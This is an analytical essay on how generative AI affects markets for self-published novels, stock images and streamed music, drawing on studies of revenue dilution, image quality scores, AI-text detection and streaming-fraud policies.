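Novels with more than 25 percent AI text, which many readers call slop, sold better over time. Their share of the sample's sales rose from almost zero in early 2023 to about 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The sample includes only novels released since January 2023, so it leaves out the older books, written without AI, that Amazon also sells.

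A few AI novels were hits. The most successful sold 80,431 copies in its first year and brought in $643,000, and each of the top 15 brought in at least $220,000. The many-draws argument predicts this pattern of rare hits among thousands of books that sell little. But AI novels made up only 10 percent of the top 5 percent of sellers, half their share of the whole sample.

The best-selling AI novels may succeed more because of familiar language than originality. Chakrabarty and Liu looked for unusual phrases of five or more words that already appeared in a handful of existing books. These phrases made up 41.6 percent of the text of best-selling AI novels, 37.2 percent for best-selling novels without AI text, and 19.1 percent for books that had won or been nominated for literary prizes. This pattern is consistent with Benzell and Fradkin's doubt that AI can produce outstanding books, although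 buyers of genre fiction may want something familiar.

### Why the catalogue grew 38-fold

Chakrabarty and Liu report that between early 2023 and early 2026 the number of novels in their sample grew 38.3-fold, and the number selling at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold. Copies sold grew only 7.3-fold and revenue 8.9-fold. They call this dilution because the number of books grew faster than revenue. Revenue per title fell, but revenue per copy rose about 22 percent, so Fortune's article is wrong to describe the result as a fall in revenue per book sold.

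Much of this growth comes from the sample itself, which contains no novel released before 2023, so the catalogue starts almost empty. With a constant number of releases per quarter, the catalogue would still have grown 13-fold in 13 quarters. The rest of the growth, a factor of about three, comes from more releases per quarter.

Revenue per title would also have fallen without AI. Suppose 100 novels come out every quarter, and each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $100 in every later one. In the first quarter, the average novel earns $1,000. In the thirteenth, 1,300 novels are on sale and together earn $220,000, or $169 each. The average has fallen by 83 percent, although each new novel still earns as much as before.

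The stronger evidence comes from comparing novels at the same age. Chakrabarty and Liu calculated launch-period revenue per title for novels released in 2023 and in 2025, counting only titles that sold at least one copy. Revenue per title fell between the two years in six of eight genres. Among novels without any AI text, it fell in seven of eight, so the decline can't be due to low-earning AI novels lowering the average.

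The exception was a group that combines fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where revenue per novel without AI text rose by 35 percent. AI text reached these genres latest and least, so the rise fits the dilution explanation. But one exception out of eight could have other causes, such as a change in readers' tastes.

Revenue per title also rose in 2024, before falling in 2025, although AI novels were spreading in both years. If AI books were steadily reducing revenue, it probably would not have risen first. Chakrabarty and Liu describe their comparisons as associational because they did not observe the same market without AI. The group of authors who write without AI may also have changed. If successful authors start using AI for some passages, they leave this group, and its average revenue falls even if no one earns less.

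Novels without AI text held about 88 percent of the places among the 25 best sellers in months and genres with few AI novels, compared with 63 percent where AI novels were most common. Part of this difference would appear even if readers chose at random, because a more common type of novel would take more of the places.

Novels without AI text had a smaller lead over AI novels in genres with many titles on Kindle Unlimited, by more than 8 percentage points in both sales and revenue. Kindle Unlimited subscribers pay about $12 a month to borrow as many books as they like, so trying an unknown novel costs them nothing extra. Weak novels therefore probably put readers off less in these genres.

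### What the detector misses

Both studies depend on Pangram. Holloway notes in *Economist Graph Shows AI-Generated Books Now Match Human Output* that this reliance has been one of the main points of discussion about the release figures. Pangram's own tests found a false-alarm rate of 0.04 percent and a miss rate of 0.14 percent, and outside researchers have also found it very accurate on longer texts.

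Even a tiny false-alarm rate matters when a program checks a novel passage by passage. If a novel has 200 passages, each with a 0.04 percent chance of a false alarm, about 8 percent of novels written entirely by people would have at least one flagged passage. Those novels would land in the middle group, with up to 25 percent AI text, so that group probably contains a fair number of human novels. The group above 25 percent is much less likely to include them, because Pangram would have to wrongly flag more than 50 passages in a human novel.

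AI text that detectors miss is a bigger problem. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, warns that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how people produced the text. If an author rewrites an AI draft sentence by sentence, Pangram may classify the book as human. Both studies therefore mostly identify AI books whose authors changed little, and may count carefully finished ones as books without AI. The gap in readers and revenue reflects unfinished AI drafts more than the use of AI in writing generally.

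Reimers and Waldfogel used previews, which adds another source of error because they could miss books with a hand-written opening and AI-generated text after it. Chakrabarty and Liu would catch such books because they used full texts.

Other researchers can't check the daily sales figures, because they come from one of the five largest American publishers, which does not allow Chakrabarty and Liu to release them. Publishers could also benefit from the result. In a copyright case against Meta, Judge Chhabria suggested that dilution might decide whether training AI on books counts as fair use, but found no evidence of it in that case. Chakrabarty and Liu selected the novels without looking at their contents, so anyone's interests are less likely to have shaped the sample.

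### When readers gain and authors lose

The gain for readers in Reimers and Waldfogel is compatible with the loss for authors in Chakrabarty and Liu. Suppose 100 human-written novels earn $1,000 each. Then 100 AI novels appear, each earning half as much as a human-written one, and readers spend 20 percent more in total. The human-written novels now earn $800 each and the AI novels $400. Readers have more to choose from and the original novels are unchanged, but their authors earn a fifth less.

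The studies disagree about how human-written books are doing. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number of readers per book stayed about the same through 2025, while Chakrabarty and Liu found lower revenue. Ratings across 30 categories and revenue in genre fiction don't necessarily rise and fall together. Reimers and Waldfogel also had to forecast most of the ratings for the newest books.

Revenue per title also differs from an author's annual earnings. An author whose three novels earn $800 each makes more than one whose two novels earn $1,000 each, but has to write a third novel. Chakrabarty and Liu found that 287 of the 385 authors who kept publishing AI novels released more books per month than before. Most of the 824 authors who tried AI did not increase their output. Neither study reports what happened to the total income of authors who never used AI.

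## Images and music

Stock images are ready-made pictures that businesses, bloggers and journalists license. Buyers see the whole image before they pay, whereas readers choose a self-published novel from a short preview. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studied one of the largest stock image marketplaces, which started selling AI images in mid-2023. The number of new images rose steeply, as it did for books, but their average quality did not fall.

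### Tennis balls with AI, Starbucks without

The marketplace announced the change in December 2022, six months before it took effect. For copyright reasons, it did not allow AI images of real brands, which gave Goldberg and Lam a comparison group that studies of AI in other markets usually lack. They collected about 3.3 million images under 1,841 narrow search terms, 395 of them brands such as Starbucks or Chanel. They compared the brands with ordinary terms such as "tennis ball" before and after the change.

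Artists had to label every image made wholly or partly with AI, and those who lied lost their accounts. All images cost buyers the same. When a customer with a $30 subscription for ten images uses one, the artist earns about $1.

*Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026), the abstract of a May talk, reports newer estimates from the same marketplace. The table shows how much ordinary searches changed compared with brand searches.

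| | 2025 paper | 2026 talk |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| New images without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Active artists | +89% | +47% |
| Active artists working without AI | −22% | −29% |
| Images sold | +48% | +82% |
| Images without AI sold | −32% | −28% |
| Quality score of new images | +0.9% | +10% |

(The paper's introduction gives 78 percent for new images and 39 percent for sales, but these are coefficients on logarithms. A coefficient of 0.786 means that output was e^0.786, or about 2.19, times what it would otherwise have been.)

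AI images enlarged the market but also displaced other work. Non-AI images lost sales partly because artists offered fewer of them, and partly because the share of new ones that sold fell by 5.6 percentage points, from an average of about 33 percent.

The growth in total sales is the least certain result. Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold, but not when, so they assumed that every sale came in the first month. When they spread the sales over later months, the estimated growth fell from 48 to 13 percent, while the loss for images made without AI stayed about the same.

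The comparison with brands could also overstate the loss of images elsewhere, because photographers who switched from tennis balls to Starbucks cups would add images to the brand searches. Goldberg and Lam repeated the analysis, giving more weight to brand searches whose images looked least like those in ordinary searches, and got largely similar results.

### How a model scored the pictures

Nobody had rated these millions of pictures, so Goldberg and Lam trained a computer model to estimate each picture's chance of selling from its content and tags. The training images were published before the policy, and half of them had sold. Given one image that sold and one that didn't, the model would give the higher score to the one that sold about 72 percent of the time. "Quality" here therefore means similarity to the pictures that buyers chose before AI arrived.

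In the 2025 paper, the average score rose by only 0.45 points, from about 49.4. That rise is small, since scores typically vary by about 2 points from one search term to another. The 10 percent in the newer estimate suggests that the size of the rise depends heavily on the measure. The score did not fall in either version.

The model could easily miss an unfinished detail. It might give a high score to an image of a smiling businessman with six fingers because images of smiling businessmen usually sell. But buyers would notice the fingers, and the images they bought also had higher scores than before.

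Variety also rose. Goldberg and Lam measured how widely new images were spread around the typical older image for the same search. The spread grew by about 6 percent in their main estimate, though the introduction gives 28 to 35 percent, depending on the measure. The newer abstract is less positive, reporting that AI images are tightly clustered, which may limit what they add. Artists working without AI moved into niches.

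### Why the pictures did not get worse

The payment rule does not explain the good result. Suppose an artist makes an AI picture in 5 minutes, it has a 24 percent chance of selling (the average for ordinary searches before AI), and a sale earns $1. The artist then makes about $2.88 an hour. If 25 more minutes of work raised the chance to 40 percent, that work would earn an extra 16 cents, or about 38 cents an hour. When every picture sells for the same price, the artist earns far more by making another picture than by improving the first.

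A likelier explanation is that the AI draft was already about as good as the pictures on sale. A stock photo of a tennis ball is a single image that doesn't have to match anything else. Stopping at the draft therefore does little harm, as with many of the writers in Noy and Zhang's experiment. Buyers can also reject a bad picture at a glance, before paying. The marketplace's staff check every submission and reject poor or repetitive ones, so the worst drafts may never have reached a buyer.

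Goldberg and Lam did not observe how long anyone worked, so they can't show whether the same artists stopped working on each image earlier. But after the policy was announced, and before anyone could sell an AI image, the number of images without AI fell by about 14 percent and their average score rose slightly, which suggests that the weaker artists left first.

The number of new images grew most for niche searches, rising by about 160 percent in the smaller markets compared with 85 percent in the larger ones. According to the paper's introduction, production in niche markets tips "almost completely" to AI, but the paper estimates that images made without AI fell by about 13 percent in small markets and 25 percent in large ones.

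AI seems to harm other artists less when the parts of a work must fit together. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a website for art in the style of Japanese comics. After the launch of a prominent image generator, illustrators who did not rely on AI posted significantly less, and their pictures got less attention from viewers. Comic artists were less affected, which Kim, Jin and Lee attribute to the need for a consistent style from panel to panel. A comic needs more finishing than a single illustration, and an app more than a single function, because their parts must work together.

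### Half the uploads, a sliver of the listening

An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Goldberg teaches, presents the image study as an early sign of what will happen in music, novels and films. So far, music has developed differently. The French streaming service Deezer has run a detector for fully AI-generated tracks since the start of 2025 and regularly publishes the results.

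The table combines figures from WIPO (the United Nations agency for intellectual property), the law firm Venable (2026), two Music In Africa articles (*AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* and *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*), Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026), and Deezer's October 13 press release, cited in Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

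| | AI tracks per day | Share of uploads | Share of plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | about 20,000 | 18% | not given |
| November 2025 | over 50,000 | 34% | about 0.5% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 1–3% |
| April 2026 | nearly 75,000 | 44% | under 3% |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

At 90,000 a day, AI uploads would total about 33 million tracks a year, roughly a third of Spotify's catalogue of about 100 million.

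People listen to AI tracks even less than the small share of plays suggests. Deezer found that up to 85 percent of plays of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8 percent across its catalogue. These plays come mostly from bots, programs that pretend to be listeners. If AI tracks get 2 percent of all plays and 85 percent of those are fake, plays of AI tracks by real people make up 0.3 percent of the total.

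That seems to conflict with another of Deezer's findings. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57 percent of the 53,000 people who switched to Deezer from other services in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the survey, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had none. But people needed only one such track to be counted. If only one saved track in a thousand were AI-generated, about 57 percent of people with 850 saved tracks would have at least one.

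Listeners also struggle to recognise AI music. In a 2025 survey for Deezer, 97 percent of people failed a blind test with two AI songs and one real one. If passing meant labelling all three correctly, one in eight would have passed by guessing at random, so many people probably assumed that every song was human. The test is weak evidence of whether the songs were good, but a typical AI track seems to pass as a finished song on first hearing.

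### How payment per play rewards volume

Spotify, Apple Music and several other services pay pro rata, which means they divide a share of their income among artists in proportion to their plays. If a service distributes $1 million in a month and counts 300 million plays, each play is worth a third of a cent.

If a musician spends 40 hours on a song that gets 50,000 plays and earns $167, they make about $4 an hour. Someone else generates a track every two minutes, and each gets 200 plays before listeners lose interest. Each track earns only 67 cents, but 30 tracks an hour bring in $20. Listeners don't have to like the tracks, as long as they play them long enough for the plays to count.

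Bots remove the need for listeners. Suppose a fraudster uploads 10,000 tracks and has bots play each one 1,000 times, which adds 10 million plays to the 300 million. The fraudster receives about $32,000. A musician with 3 million real plays now gets $9,677 instead of $10,000, because the fake plays take a share of a fixed pool. Cheap tracks make the fraud harder to detect because the fraudster can spread the plays across many of them, whereas 10 million plays of one unknown song would look suspicious.

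Pro rata payment also makes the fraud profitable. A bot account that plays three-minute tracks day and night produces 14,400 plays a month, worth $48 at a third of a cent each, on a subscription that might cost $12. An artist who bought their own pictures on the image marketplace would lose money, because each $3 spent would return only $1.

### Changing the reward

Streaming services have tried several remedies, and these affect the producer of 30 tracks an hour in different ways.

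Since 2024, Spotify has paid no recording royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays in the past year. A producer with thirty tracks at 200 plays each would earn nothing from them, and would do better to make one that people return to. But bots can easily meet the threshold, and the rule also costs a beginner with 900 real plays about $3.

Deezer keeps fully AI-generated tracks out of its automatic suggestions and its editors' playlists. If three quarters of the 200 plays came from suggestions, the producer's earnings would fall from $20 an hour to $5. The rule applies equally to careful and careless AI tracks, so it gives producers no reason to improve a track that will stay fully AI-generated.

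Paul (2026) reports in *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’* that the streaming service Tidal planned to label music that is almost completely AI-generated and pay nothing for it. Someone who records their own vocals over an AI backing might still get paid, which would reward at least some human work.

Since September, Spotify has put an "AI Persona" badge on artist profiles that seem to represent an invented person, and it leaves them out of recommendations unless a listener follows such profiles. Spotify says the badge concerns the artist's public identity, not how the music was made, so a real person who uploads 500 generated tracks under their own name would not get one.

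Since July, Deezer has removed fully AI-generated tracks that someone promotes with fake plays or that nobody has played for six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. An unplayed track earns nothing, but deleting it ends its chance of becoming a hit later.

In September 2025, Spotify announced a spam filter that would look for mass uploads, duplicates and artificially short tracks, and stop recommending them. It said it had removed over 75 million spam tracks in the previous 12 months, a period in which AI tools spread quickly. Not all of these tracks were made with AI, and Spotify did not say how many were.

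Spotify gave the figure of 75 million again this October, in its update a year later. Paul describes these as tracks removed for serious or repeated rule violations, but Spotify may have just repeated its earlier total. The update also says Spotify took another 50 million tracks out of its recommendations. Holt (2026), in *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem*, points out that Spotify has not necessarily deleted them.

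### Did it work?

Daily uploads of AI tracks to Deezer rose from 10,000 in January 2025 to nearly 90,000 this autumn, although the company labelled them, stopped recommending them and refused to pay for fake plays. Distributors usually send a track to many services at once, so one service's rules take away only part of the uploader's reward.

The measures may have protected listeners better. AI tracks rose from 39 to about 50 percent of uploads this year, while their share of plays stayed between 1 and 3 percent. But that share could have tripled within this range, and it was only about 0.5 percent in November 2025, when Deezer was already withholding recommendations. Most new tracks find few listeners even without a filter, so the low share alone is not enough to show that the filter works.

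Deezer's chief executive told French radio that the service filters out 99.9 percent of AI-made music (RTL, *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour*, 2026). If that is right, about 90 of the 90,000 AI tracks a day still get through. Deezer sells its detector to other companies, so it has an interest in reporting a high figure.

Spotify reports that the tracks listeners skipped, ignored or disliked were "consistently ones identified as slop or spam". Part of this match is to be expected, because Spotify's filter uses listener engagement as one of its signals, along with upload patterns and AI detectors. The match would be strong evidence if Spotify had identified the tracks without looking at listeners' behaviour.

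The payment rules have the clearest effect because services do not pay for the fake plays they catch. In the example, catching 85 percent of the bots' plays would cut the fraudster's income from about $32,000 to about $5,000. Nobody outside the companies knows how many fake plays go uncaught.

A trade study that Wendel cites predicts AI could put nearly a quarter of creators' revenue at risk by 2028. Deezer's figures on real listening suggest that fully AI-generated tracks are still far from taking that share, though AI could also cost musicians money in other ways, such as lost commissions for film and advertising music.

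### Why pictures and songs may differ

Three conditions might explain why AI improved the image marketplace slightly but mostly burdened the streaming services.

| | Stock images | Streamed music |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing needed | Little for a single picture | Little for a track that plays in the background, more for a song people return to |
| Quality visible before paying | Yes, the buyer sees the whole picture | No, subscribers pay monthly and hear a track only once it plays |
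| Who pays for sorting | The marketplace checks each image, and artists who mislabel one risk their accounts | The services pay for detection, and other musicians lose income when it fails |

The amount of finishing work needed probably explains the least about the difference between the image and music markets. A single picture and a short track are both small products, and AI makes both well enough to pass a quick inspection. Finishing work may matter more within each market, as the comics on Pixiv suggest.

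Stock image and music markets both pay creators by the number of uses, but what buyers see before paying seems to matter more. Someone who licenses an image has looked at it and wants it for a purpose, whereas a song may play while the listener is busy with something else, or with no listener at all. A use of a stock image is therefore much better evidence that somebody valued it.

The harm that bad items do may then depend on how hard it is to sort them out. On the image marketplace, buyers could also filter out AI images, and artists had a reason to label them honestly. Uploaders of AI music who lose an account can open another, much like the people who sent false bug reports to curl.

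Comparing two markets cannot establish any of this, because they differ in other ways too. Goldberg and Lam's data come mostly from 2022 and 2023, when image generators were weaker and fewer people used them, while the music figures run to this autumn. Their study also has a comparison group and a quality score, which the streaming figures lack. Nobody has measured whether the average song on Deezer has got better or worse.

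Streaming services offer a way to test part of the explanation. The same AI track often appears on Spotify, Deezer and Tidal, which pay for and recommend it under different rules. Researchers with access to the play counts could compare how the track does on each service and check whether uploaders who lose money on all three start making fewer tracks or better ones.
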